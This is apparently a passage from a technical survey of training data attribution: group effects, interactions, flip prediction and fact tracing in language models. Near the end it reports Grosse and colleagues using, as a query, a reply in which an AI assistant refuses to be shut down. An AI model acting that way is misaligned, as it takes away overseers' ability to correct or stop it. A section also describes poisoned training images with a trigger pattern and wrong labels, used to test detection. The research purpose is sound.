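Two versions, MAGE and SPELL, choose the combinations differently. MAGE uses the directions that account for most of the total size of the query gradients, which keeps the total squared error low. SPELL rescales the queries so that each counts about equally, using estimates it updates after each sweep.

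Chen and colleagues tested both on 500 queries, using ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and the 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories. The table shows the error relative to the exact scores and the LDS for removing a random 1% of the data.

| Model | Backward sweeps | Method | Error | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 50 | MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| | 50 | SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| | 100 | MAGE | 0.16 | 0.34 |
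| | 100 | SPELL | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| | 500 | MAGIC | 0 | 0.91 |
| Language model | 50 | MAGE | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| | 50 | SPELL | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| | 100 | MAGE | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| | 100 | SPELL | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| | 500 | MAGIC | 0 | 0.995 |

SPELL reaches about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the backward sweeps. MAGE has much smaller errors but predicts retraining less well. At 100 sweeps, its LDS was 0.36, compared with 0.45 for random combinations.

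This happens because a few queries dominate the total error. In a larger test with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the quarter with the largest scores accounted for 99.2% of the total squared size. With 500 sweeps, MAGE had an LDS of 0.92 for that quarter and only 0.35 for the quarter with the smallest scores. SPELL had 0.76 for the largest and 0.59 for the smallest. The small scores are predictable in principle, since MAGIC reached 0.88 on them.

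The length of a query's gradient almost perfectly predicts the size of its scores, so a user can check for this imbalance before running any sweeps. If only a few queries matter, running MAGIC on each of them is better. For hundreds of queries, the obvious alternatives are EK-FAC and TRAK, which by Ilyas and Engstrom's timings take about as long as 20 to 100 backward sweeps. Chen and colleagues didn't include either in their comparison, so it isn't clear whether SPELL would predict retraining better than these methods for the same computation.

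## Do the scores of single examples add up when many are removed?

Most attribution methods predict the effect of removing a group of training examples by adding up their individual scores. The sum can be wrong even if every score is exact, because the effect of removing one example depends on which others remain.

### Two errors in one sum

In the toy data, removing A alone raises f(1) by 0.1 and removing C alone lowers it by 0.5, so the two changes sum to −0.4. Removing both leaves only B, so the fit becomes w = 1 and f(1) falls by 0.5. The influence estimates sum to −0.333. Of the total error of 0.167, 0.067 comes from errors in the single scores and 0.1 from the interaction between A and C.

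| Examples removed | Change in f(1) after refitting | Sum of leave-one-out effects | Sum of influence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +2.5 | +1.1 | +0.417 |
| A and C | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.333 |
| B and C | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.083 |

The exact effects of removing B and C separately add up to a change in the wrong direction. Removing C lowers the output by 0.5 while B is present, but by 1.5 after B is removed. The influence estimates are less accurate for each example, but their sum is closer to the actual change. Correcting single scores for leverage therefore doesn't guarantee a better prediction for a group. Exact derivatives don't guarantee one either, and MAGIC's accuracy falls as a larger share of the data is removed.

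### Why examples interact

For linear regression, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give the exact effect of removing two examples i and j:

Δᵢⱼ = [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)(Δᵢ + Δⱼ) + hᵢⱼ x_qᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹(xᵢrⱼ + xⱼrᵢ)] / [(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ) − hᵢⱼ²].

Here Δᵢ is the leave-one-out effect of example i, hᵢ is its leverage, rᵢ is the model's output minus the target, and x_q is the query's input. The cross-leverage hᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xⱼ measures how much the two examples constrain the same direction in parameter space. If it is zero, the formula reduces to Δᵢ + Δⱼ. For A and C it is 1/6, and the formula gives −0.333/0.667 = −0.5.

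The denominator describes the loss of curvature. Each leave-one-out effect allows for the curvature that one example takes away, but removing two similar examples takes more from the same direction, so the parameters move further. Duplicates are the extreme case. With two copies of C in the toy data, deleting one lowers f(1) by 0.357 and deleting both lowers it by 0.857, which is 2.4 times as much. In general, removing all c copies of an example with leverage h has

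c(1 − h)/(1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. This ratio is always greater than c, and it grows without limit as the copies approach a combined leverage of 1.

Examples can also mask one another without being copies. A and B both lie on the line y = x and limit how far C pulls the fit up. Removing A raises f(1) by only 0.1 if B remains, but by 1.5 if B has already been removed. A's leave-one-out effect is therefore a poor guide to its importance in the pair.

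The second term in the numerator can make effects cancel. Once C is removed, A and B agree perfectly, so removing A as well changes nothing instead of producing the expected rise of 0.1.

### Large groups in convex models

Errors in the sums matter less if the sums still rank groups correctly. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, using regularised logistic regression on five data sets, including spam emails, hospital records and MNIST. For each data set they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Some groups were random, but they filled most with examples that had similar features, similar gradients or a large influence on the same query, to make the approximation as inaccurate as possible.

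The Spearman correlation between summed influence estimates and the results of retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99, even though many estimates were far too small. The estimates didn't consistently understate the effect for groups whose removal lowered the test loss, probably in part because the loss flattens out as it approaches zero, while a straight-line estimate keeps falling.

The largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, which probably made the groups easier to rank. But Koh and colleagues also found high correlations for naturally occurring groups. In a data set of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, the correlation for the effect of removing one worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

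Most of the error came from using curvature calculated with the group included. A Newton step that recalculates the curvature without the group predicted the effects much more accurately, though it was less accurate on the hospital records than elsewhere. On the toy data, this step is exact for every pair. But it needs a new inverse Hessian for each group, whereas summed scores reuse one inverse for all groups.

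Koh and colleagues could not fully explain the high correlations. They constructed data in which the summed estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs, and other data in which groups of duplicates have such different leverage that the two estimates barely correlate. The good results therefore depend on properties of real data that the theory doesn't identify. The experiments also did not include neural networks.

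### Searching for the most influential group

A method can rank typical groups well and still miss the group with the largest effect. Hu and colleagues study how to find the set of at most k examples whose removal changes a chosen output the most. The usual shortcut is to score every example once and take the top k.

Suppose one pair of duplicates has a leverage of 0.4 per copy, and removing one copy changes the output by 1. A second pair has a leverage of 0.1 per copy, and removing one copy changes the output by 2. Taking the top two scores selects the second pair. By the formula for duplicates, removing both copies changes the output by 4.5 for the second pair and by 6 for the first. The top-k shortcut can therefore miss the pair with the larger joint effect, even when the scores are exact leave-one-out effects.

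A different mistake comes from cancellation, in which removing two examples together has less effect than removing only one of them. This can happen even when those two examples have the largest positive effects when removed separately.

An adaptive search removes the top example, refits the model, scores the remaining examples again and repeats. In the toy data, a search for the largest rise in f(1) removes B first. This raises A's leave-one-out effect from 0.1 to 1.5, because B was masking it. Hu and colleagues prove that, in a family of regressions with cancellation, the adaptive search finds the best pair to remove if that pair includes the most influential single example. Without that condition, it can fail. In the example with two pairs of duplicates, it first removes a copy from the wrong pair and never restores it.

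They compared the two searches on a regression for concrete strength, a logistic regression and a small network trained on 5,000 MNIST images. The adaptive search found groups with larger average effects at every group size tested. For the network, selecting up to 50 images for each of 50 queries took about 28 hours, even though the search removed five images at a time and continued training from the previous model. The same search would be impractical for a large language model.

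Hu and colleagues also question the LDS, because a method might score well by fitting the additive assumption rather than by accurately describing the data's effects. How serious this problem is depends on how close to additive the outputs are over the random subsets that the LDS uses.

### When is a linear function of the training set enough?

A linear datamodel predicts a model's output by adding a constant and a fixed contribution from each example included in the training set. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) shows how accurate this prediction can be when each example is included independently with probability p.

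A model's output can be written as a constant, plus a term for each training example, a term for each pair, and so on up to the whole data set. These terms are uncorrelated over random training sets. The best linear datamodel keeps only the constant and the single-example terms, so its average squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the terms it omits. The effect it assigns to each example is that example's average leave-one-out effect over random training sets.

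We can estimate the error without fitting the datamodel. Take two random training sets whose overlap depends on a number ρ, from 0 for independent sets to 1 for identical ones. The average product of the two models' outputs is

h(ρ) = B₀ + B₁ρ + B₂ρ² + …,

where Bₖ is the squared weight of the terms that involve k examples. Interactions among many examples fade quickly as the overlap shrinks. Measuring h at a few values of ρ gives estimates of B₀ and B₁, and subtracting them from h(1) leaves the error. The number of training runs needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the data set.

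Saunshi and colleagues applied this to the margins of 1,000 test examples. For almost half of them, the error was less than 10% of h(1). The fit was best for examples that the models usually got confidently right or wrong, and much worse for those near the decision boundary.

This result is weaker evidence for additivity than it seems, because h(1) includes B₀, the square of the average margin. If a margin averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1, h(1) is 26 and the error can't exceed 4% of it, even if interactions cause all of the variation. For queries with large margins, a low percentage may therefore reflect only the size of B₀.

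Additivity also depends on which output is measured. Suppose a model classifies a query correctly only if its training set includes more than half of 20 related examples, and each example is present with probability 0.9. Removing one of them changes the answer in about one training set in 31,000. The effects of the 20 single removals on the probability of a correct answer add up to about 0.0006, but removing all 20 examples lowers that probability from almost 1 to 0. Saunshi and colleagues prove that in such cases the gap between the summed effects and the group's effect can grow exponentially with the size of the group.

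If the probability instead follows a smooth S-shaped curve, its log-odds can be linear in the number of related examples. The effects of removing single examples then add up exactly for the log-odds but not for the probability. This is a reason to compute scores for a margin instead of a probability, though real margins may not be linear either.

### Adding interactions to influence functions

Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, keep the summed estimate of how the parameters move but allow for curvature in the output. If δ is the summed movement, their estimate is

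∇f · δ + ½ δᵀH_f δ,

where f is the output of interest and H_f is its Hessian. Expanding the second term gives one contribution for every pair of examples in the group.

The influences of A and C on the loss for a query with a true value of 2 sum to 0.167. Adding the pairwise term raises the estimate to 0.222, still well below the true change of 0.375, because δ is still computed with the curvature from before the removal. If the output is f(1), which is linear in w, the pairwise term is zero.

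In six combinations of data set and model, Heo and colleagues retrained without groups of similar examples and measured the change in average test loss. Adding the pairwise term improved the Spearman correlation with the measured changes in all six, by up to 0.67. They also used the term to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, on each of seven tasks. The average test score was 66.85, compared with 57.31 for the examples with the highest additive scores and 63.00 for a random choice. Additive selection can do worse than a random choice because near-copies of the same useful example all get high scores, so it selects many of them.

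Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, correct the parameter movement instead. They divide the group into clusters and reweight each cluster's summed influence, using an objective that subtracts the removed examples' curvature. For A and C, this gives the correct −0.5 even with a single cluster. In their experiments, the method explained more of the variation in group effects than plain sums did, but they measured those effects with the PBRF, so the improvement may not hold for retraining.

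### Learning interactions from retrained models

Another approach is to fit a more flexible datamodel to the results of training on many subsets. With d groups of training data there are 2ᵈ possible subsets, far too many to train on. The tensor network datamodels of Heidari and colleagues assume that a few patterns explain most of the outcomes. In the simplest version, the predicted output is

Σᵣ Πⱼ (αᵣⱼ + βᵣⱼzⱼ),

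where zⱼ is 1 if group j is present and 0 otherwise. Each product can represent an interaction among all the groups at once, yet R products need only 2dR numbers.

Heidari and colleagues tested this on a reasoning task with 24 groups of data, some redundant and some useful only in combination. They trained models on 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets. On new subsets, the best tensor model had a normalised squared error of 0.071, compared with 0.669 for a linear datamodel and 0.257 for the best other nonlinear model. When they removed every group that taught one required step, the tensor model's typical error in predicting the change was 1.395, compared with 2.741 for the linear datamodel.

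They designed that task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on facts about sport and music, a single tensor model explained 67% of the variation between new subsets, and a linear model explained 58%. On a news classification task, simpler models often estimated the groups' contributions better. The method needs hundreds of training runs and scores groups of data, so it suits questions about a few dozen sources better than ones about single documents.

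### Scoring a group by the uncertainty it removes

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a group of training examples by how much removing it would increase the uncertainty of the prediction for a query. It approximates the trained network with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, built from the network's gradients. Removing one of two near-duplicates adds little uncertainty if the other provides the same information, but removing both can add a lot.

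For the toy model with almost no prior information, the score is half the logarithm of the ratio of total curvature before removal to total curvature after it. A and C score 0.091 each and 0.203 together, so the score includes their interaction. The score measures how much an example informs a prediction, but it doesn't depend on the targets. A and C therefore have equal scores even though removing them moves f(1) in opposite directions.

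Tailor and colleagues used a related score to choose 1% of CIFAR-10 for training a new network. This score measures how much training on a group alone would reduce the uncertainty. They added examples one at a time and updated the scores after each choice. The network reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for a random 1% and 23.2% for the examples with the highest EK-FAC influence scores. Much of the additive methods' disadvantage came from choosing too many images of some classes. Balancing the classes helped considerably and often put the best additive methods ahead of the original removal-based score, but the additive methods still did worse than the related score.

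In a second test, some training images were given a small pattern and wrong labels, so that the pattern caused errors on test images. The version that measures the uncertainty added by removal found all 50 relevant training images among its top 50, while EK-FAC found about 6%. But simply comparing the network's internal representations of the images found 98.5%, so this test gives little evidence that the improvement over EK-FAC came from modelling interactions.

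## Do attribution scores predict which predictions flip?

Attribution scores can find sets of training examples whose removal flips a prediction, and several teams have confirmed this by retraining. There is much less evidence that the scores can predict which predicted labels will change when someone has already chosen the examples to remove. Whether a label changes depends on the size of the effect, but most tests of attribution check only the order of the effects.

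### What a flip forecast needs

Predicting a flip requires both the current margin and the size of the change. In the toy data, the margin is 0.45. Removing C lowers it by 0.5, which flips the prediction, but the estimated influence is only 0.417, which would not be enough to flip it.

The error of 0.083 matters here only because the margin is between 0.417 and 0.5. If the margin were 0.6, the same estimate would correctly predict no flip. In general, when a removal lowers the margin, the prediction is wrong if the current margin lies between the estimated fall and the true one. An estimate of 0.05 for a true fall of 0.5 would be wrong about every query with a margin between 0.05 and 0.5.

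Errors this large do occur. When Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC, the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude. Retraining a few models would give a factor for rescaling the predictions, but a single factor can't correct errors that differ between examples, as they do when leverage varies. However, their experiment measured losses and did not count how many predicted labels changed.

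Because of training noise, the same removal may flip the label with one seed but not with another, so a probability is more informative than a yes-or-no forecast. Suppose the errors in earlier margin forecasts were roughly normal around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A predicted margin of 0.033 would then mean a 37% chance of a flip.

### Removing the top-ranked examples

The most common experiment on flips is a removal test:

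1. Choose queries that the model classifies correctly, and score all the training examples for each one.
2. For one query, remove the k examples with the highest positive scores.
3. Retrain with several random seeds and check whether the models now misclassify the query on average.
4. Repeat this for other queries and other values of k, and count the flips at each k.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen examples for comparison.

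Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling*, the conference paper on SOURCE. They used 100 queries per task, six values of k and three seeds, which can require retraining 1,800 models for each method and task. Removing SOURCE's top-ranked examples flipped more queries than removing those chosen by influence functions, TracIn, TRAK or a comparison of the network's internal representations. The advantage was larger when training had stopped early or had two stages. On CIFAR-10, SOURCE did well in this test even though it did not have the highest LDS, so the two tests can favour different methods.

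The random baseline removed only examples from the query's own class. This is a stricter comparison than removing random examples from all classes, because a network trained on fewer cats will probably get slightly worse at recognising cats, whichever ones are removed.

A flip rate can be misleading on its own. To save computation, Bae, Lin and colleagues stopped testing a query once it had flipped and counted it as flipped at every larger k, so a flip caused by noise stays in the total. If noise had a 5% chance of flipping a query at each value of k, about a quarter of the queries would have flipped by the sixth value. The choice of queries, however, lowers the flip rate. A query was included only if all five models trained on the full data classified it correctly, which excludes many queries near the decision boundary, where flips are easiest to cause.

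### How many images does a prediction depend on?

In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes a network misclassify a given CIFAR-10 test image on average. They studied 300 random test images and had already fitted a linear datamodel for each.

They removed the 10 training images with the largest datamodel weights, then 20, then 40 and so on, retraining each time and measuring the average margin. They then estimated how many removals would bring the margin to zero, and added 20% to be safe. For more than 90% of the test images, retraining without this final set caused a misclassification.

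For about half of the test images, the set of training images whose removal flipped the prediction had at most 250 images (0.5% of the training data). For a fifth, it had fewer than 40. These numbers are upper limits, because the search could have missed a smaller set. The same search worked much worse with rankings from influence functions, TracIn or distances between internal representations. Even with the best of these rankings, flipping a fifth of the test images required removing more than 600 training images per test image, and only 60% of the sets flipped the prediction when the model was retrained without them.

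The experiment shows that predictions can depend on surprisingly few images, but it only partly tests forecasting. The datamodel ranked the images for removal, but the number to remove was determined by retraining. A method could therefore do well in this experiment without being able to predict the size of any change.

A second experiment in *Datamodels* does test predicted changes. For each test image, the team chose 30 sets of 10 to 1,280 training images. Some sets contained the images with the most positive or most negative datamodel weights, and the rest came from the three other rankings. The team added up the datamodel weights in each set to predict the change in margin, then compared that prediction with the change after retraining. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW, a collection of satellite images.

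This is a strong result because the team fitted the datamodels to random subsets and tested them on deliberately chosen ones. The wide range of set sizes probably raised the correlation, since removing 1,280 influential images almost always has a larger effect than removing 10. The correlation also doesn't measure how many labels the predictions got right.

### Finding a flipping set without retraining

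Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, tried to find flipping sets using influence functions alone. They classified texts with L2-regularised logistic regression, a setting in which influence functions are fairly reliable. Their simpler search estimates how much removing each training example would change the predicted probability for the query. It sorts the examples by this estimate and adds up the changes until the total would move the probability past the classification threshold. If the total never gets that far, the search returns no set.

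A second version tries to shrink the set. It uses a Newton step to approximate the model trained without those examples, recalculates their influence at the new parameters, and looks for a smaller group among them whose removal would be enough to flip the prediction. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which took 2.3 passes on average.

The team then removed each set and retrained the model. The table shows how often the searches found a set, what share of those sets actually flipped the prediction, and how many examples they contained on average. The model receives the texts as either word counts or BERT embeddings. The shares of sets that flipped the prediction are approximate because they are calculated from rounded percentages.

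| Data and features | Found a set | Confirmed, simple | Confirmed, iterative | Set size, simple | Set size, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word counts | 78% | 100% | 100% | 247 | 151 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 79% | 96% | 91% | 484 | 303 |
| Essay grades, word counts | 12% | 100% | 92% | 352 | 134 |
| Essay grades, BERT | 9% | 100% | 89% | 484 | 135 |
| Emotions, word counts | 91% | 100% | 100% | 500 | 345 |
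| Emotions, BERT | 83% | 94% | 86% | 524 | 327 |
| Hate speech, word counts | 67% | 97% | 90% | 808 | 415 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 53% | 92% | 83% | 546 | 239 |
| Tweets, word counts | 99% | 99% | 92% | 345 | 177 |
| Tweets, BERT | 90% | 81% | 76% | 858 | 569 |

The iterative search found much smaller sets, but retraining confirmed fewer of them. One likely reason is that ordinary influence estimates tend to be too small, so the simple search removes more examples than necessary, which leaves some room for error. The iterative search avoids much of this excess, but it stops as soon as the estimate crosses the threshold, so a slight overestimate is enough to keep the prediction from flipping after retraining.

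The searches also missed many flips. For about nine in ten of the essay queries, they found no set of training examples whose removal would flip the prediction, although such a set almost certainly existed. If we deleted every training example with the predicted label, the model would train only on the other label and would almost always predict it. That set could be far too large to be interesting, but because it exists, failing to find one reflects a limit of the search.

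Part of the problem may be that the method adds up changes in probability. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.99, and removing some examples would lower the log-odds by 6. The probability would fall to about 0.20. But the probability curve is very flat near 0.99, so a straight-line estimate gives a fall of only 0.06, to 0.93, which would not flip the prediction. Adding up changes in the log-odds would avoid this error.

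Yang, Jain and Wallace suggest that people could contest automated decisions by using sets of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction. In one of their examples, the model wrongly classified a positive film review as negative. Removing one negative review from the training data reversed the prediction, although the two reviews had little in common beyond mentioning sex and drugs. Yang et al. note that several different sets might each flip the same prediction, which would make an argument based on one of them harder to settle.

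The model's confidence only partly predicts the size of the set. Confident predictions generally needed more removals, but some flipped after only a few. A flip forecast based on confidence alone would miss these cases.

### Changing labels instead of removing examples

Relabelling training examples usually flips a prediction with fewer changes than removing them. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) adapts the simple search to relabelling and compares the average number of examples relabelled with the average number removed. The table uses the better of the paper's two removal methods.

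| Data | Training examples | Relabelled | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 67 | 440 |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 139 | 637 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49 | 412 |

The gradient for logistic regression shows why changing an example's label can affect a model more than removing the example. For an example with inputs x and label y, the gradient is (p − y)x, where p is the predicted probability of label 1. If the label is 1 and the model already predicts 0.9, the gradient is −0.1x, so removing the example changes the total gradient very little. Changing the label to 0 makes the gradient 0.9x, a change of x, which is ten times as large. Ilyas, Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks. For half of the CIFAR-10 test images, mislabelling 35 training images chosen for that test image was enough to flip the prediction, compared with removing about 250.

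When the sets of training examples found by the relabelling paper's search were relabelled and the model was retrained, the prediction flipped for between 51% and 87% of the sets, depending on the data and features. These results don't support the abstract's claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples "can always flip a prediction". On film reviews with word counts as features, the search found a set for every query, but only 72% of the predictions flipped. The removal search had found sets for only 78% of queries on the same data, but all of those predictions flipped after retraining, so a search that finds more sets doesn't necessarily flip more predictions.

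### When dropping a little data reverses a conclusion

Statisticians face the same problem when a study's conclusion depends on whether an estimated effect is positive or negative. The sign corresponds to the predicted label, and the size of the effect to the margin. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) ask how much an estimate could change if an analyst dropped up to a small share of the data, such as 1%.

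Checking every subset is impractical even for small studies. With 400 data points, there are about a billion ways to drop four, and checking them all at one second each would take more than 33 years. The method therefore calculates the influence of each data point on the estimate, drops the points that push it furthest in the direction of interest, and adds up their influences. The same calculation works for statistical significance, which also depends on whether a quantity crosses a threshold.

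The analyst can then rerun the analysis without those points. If the conclusion changes, it must depend on a small part of the data, even if the influence estimates were inaccurate. If the conclusion doesn't change, removing a different small set might still reverse it.

Several well-known results in economics depended on a very small part of the data. In a Mexican trial of microcredit, removing one household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the estimated average effect on profit. In an Oregon study of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme, removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of some estimated effects on health. Other results in the same set of studies held up even without 5% or 10% of the data.

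A result can be fragile even when the sample is large and has no outliers. Suppose a million measurements follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error is 0.001, so the mean is 20 standard errors above zero, which is overwhelming evidence that it is positive. Yet dropping the highest 1% of the measurements lowers the mean by about 0.027 and makes it negative. Collecting more data would shrink the standard error, but it wouldn't change the effect of dropping 1%. Broderick and colleagues show that this holds much more generally, because fragility depends on the size of the effect relative to the noise in the data.

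*Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same measure to studies of gene activity. According to the paper, the approximation works best for small removals. This drawback is limited, because an analyst probably won't worry about a result that changes only after a large part of the data is removed.

### Flips that the scores miss

A second analysis can show that a predicted flip doesn't happen, but it can't find flips that the scores failed to predict. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, looked for such failures in ordinary linear regression. They used cases where they knew that dropping at most 1% of the data could reverse the sign of a coefficient, and checked whether different methods found a set of data points that did so.

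The table covers three of the methods. One adds up influence scores, as Broderick and colleagues do, and another adds up exact leave-one-out effects. The third is a greedy search that uses exact effects and works like the adaptive search Hu and colleagues tested.

| Data | Points | Points to drop | Coefficient before and after | Influence scores | Leave-one-out effects | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
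| Simulated, one outlier | 1,001 | 1 | 1 to −1 | missed | found | found |
| Simulated, small cluster | 1,010 | 10 | 0.52 to −0.99 | missed | missed | found |
| Gene activity in mice | 65,539 | 172 | 0.536 to −0.003 | missed | missed | found |
| House prices | 340 | 3 | 208 to −7 | missed | missed | found |
| Sparrow measurements | 130 | 1 | −0.69 to 0.40 | found | found | found |

An influence score can fail completely, as it does for the single outlier. The outlier lies so far from the other points that the fitted line passes almost exactly through it. Its residual (the distance from the line) is therefore close to zero, and so is its influence score, even though this point alone determines the slope. Example D in the toy model has an influence of zero for the same reason. Huang and colleagues prove that the influence score of such a point shrinks towards zero as the point moves further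 away.

Exact leave-one-out effects solve this problem for one outlier but not for a cluster, because the points in a cluster mask one another. The greedy search succeeded in every test except on artificial data that Huang and colleagues constructed to make it fail. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 inputs, the greedy search took about 76 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for influence scores.

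If an attribution method finds no small set of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction, that is weak evidence that the prediction is robust. In a simple regression, an analyst can often spot the outliers by plotting the data, as Huang and colleagues recommend. There is no such plot for a neural network with millions of parameters, and retraining it after every removal usually takes too much compute.

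### Correcting a prediction by brief fine-tuning

We can use attribution scores to choose examples that should correct a wrong answer, then train the finished model on them a little further, instead of removing examples and retraining. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* recommends this approach because the scores become less accurate as training continues.

Suppose "no" is the correct answer in the toy data. Extra training on B should help, because the model's output for B is above its target. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step lowers f(1) from 1.5 to 1.3. If every step were that large, the third would take the output below the threshold of 1.05. But the steps shrink as the model fits B better, so the label doesn't flip until the fifth step. Even over so few steps, extrapolating from the current slope gives the right direction but predicts the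 flip two steps too early.

A successful correction is also weak evidence of what would happen if the original training data changed. If we double B's weight in the toy data and refit the model to all the examples, f(1) falls only to 1.3 and the answer stays "yes". Fine-tuning on B alone flips the label because A and C no longer affect the updates. To test whether attribution scores help, an experimenter would need to compare fine-tuning on the examples they select with fine-tuning on random examples of the correct class, and check how many other predictions change.

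### Forecasting flips for a given removal

All of these searches choose a set of training examples to suit one query. People who manage training data often start with a set of examples and want to know which queries it affects. For example, a company that has to delete one publisher's articles may want to know which of its model's answers will change. Most of the answers probably don't depend on those articles.

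To test whether attribution scores predict flips, an experimenter should choose sets of training examples to remove without looking at the scores, retrain several times without each set, and record which queries flip. The results can then be used to calculate precision, the share of predicted flips that happen, and recall, the share of actual flips that were predicted. Accuracy is a poor measure because flips are usually rare. If 2% of queries flip, a method that never predicts a flip is 98% accurate.

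The table applies this to the toy data, removing every possible single example and pair. The label is "yes" when f(1) is above 1.05.

| Examples removed | f(1) after refitting | Influence estimate | Sum of leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6, yes | 1.583, yes | 1.6, yes |
| B | 2.5, yes | 1.833, yes | 2.5, yes |
| C | 1.0, no | 1.083, yes | 1.0, no |
| A and B | 4.0, yes | 1.917, yes | 2.6, yes |
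| A and C | 1.0, no | 1.167, yes | 1.1, yes |
| B and C | 1.0, no | 1.417, yes | 2.0, yes |

Three of the six removals flip the label. The influence estimates predict none of these flips, so their recall is zero, although they rank the three single removals perfectly. The leave-one-out effects correctly predict one flip and no others, so their precision is 100% and their recall is one in three. They miss the other two flips only because the examples interact.

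If a method gives probabilities, we can also check its calibration. For example, of the predictions it gives a 30% chance of flipping, about 30% should flip. A calibrated forecast is useful even when it is uncertain, because a company could use it to estimate how many answers will change or to decide which ones to check by retraining.

An attribution method should also do better than a forecast that ignores the training data. The simplest such forecast is that the queries with the smallest current margins will flip, whichever examples are removed. This could be hard to beat when the removed examples are random, because most flips will then be in queries with small margins. A fair comparison would have both methods predict the same number of flips and count how many each gets right. The experimenter should also retrain on the full data with new seeds, since some predicted labels will change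 even if nothing is removed.

None of the flip experiments described here includes all of these measures. The confirmation rates in the two papers on flipping sets are a kind of precision, but only for sets that the search chose. Neither paper reports recall or calibration, or compares its forecasts with ones based on the margin alone. The removal test for SOURCE counts flips but doesn't predict which queries will flip at each k. The second experiment in *Datamodels* comes closest, because it predicts margin changes for fixed sets and compares them with the changes after retraining. Anyone with the data could add each predicted change to the query's current margin to forecast flips, then score those forecasts for precision and recall.

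## Do high-scoring documents cause what a language model says?

Researchers can seldom repeat the pretraining of a large language model, so most studies judge attribution scores by reading the highest-ranked documents. This indirect test gives weak evidence about causes, and it can overlook documents that look unrelated but affected the answer. Researchers can get better evidence from small models and fine-tuning, where they can change the data and train again.

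### Reading the top of the ranking

In 2023 Grosse and colleagues compared language models ranging from 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One of their queries was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to be shut down. For the smallest model, the top-ranked texts shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about subjects like Anglican bishops and Israeli coalition politics. For the largest model, they included a story in which a ship's computer asks the departing crew to stay and another about a man close to death in a desert. Both stories share the reply's theme of wanting to go on living, though they have few words in common with it.

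Even in large models, a training text's influence fell almost to zero when it contained the query's key phrases in the opposite order. Influence was spread over many texts, which suggests that the models didn't usually copy their answers from a few memorised passages.

Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining data and didn't retrain any models to check the rankings. The change with scale could therefore come from how larger models generalise or from what the scores measure in those models. Grosse and colleagues also expected influence functions to miss large reorganisations of a network during training, through which some abilities may arise.

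### Documents that state the answer

Factual queries allow a stricter check, because a reader can judge whether a document supports the answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) applied TrackStar to an 8-billion-parameter model and searched all 365 million passages of its training data. They used 5,415 facts as queries and compared TrackStar with BM25, a keyword search that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words.

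They also tested whether the retrieved passages affected the model by training the finished model for one step on a single retrieved passage and measuring the change in the probability of the right answer. The last column of the table shows the average change over the top ten passages for each fact.

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in the answer's probability |
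|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| TrackStar without its curvature estimate | 39.3% | 0.252 | +1.95% |
| The same, without scaling gradients to equal length | 1.5% | 0.003 | +0.04% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences TrackStar selected raised the answer's probability by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for sentences known to state the fact.

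The one-step test favours gradient methods because a gradient score estimates roughly the effect of a small training step. The test also measures what the model would gain from seeing a passage once more at the end of training, which can differ from what it learned from the passage originally. In the toy data, for example, A's effect changes during training. The test results are therefore good evidence that TrackStar predicts small changes to the finished model, but weak evidence that its top passages taught the model the fact.

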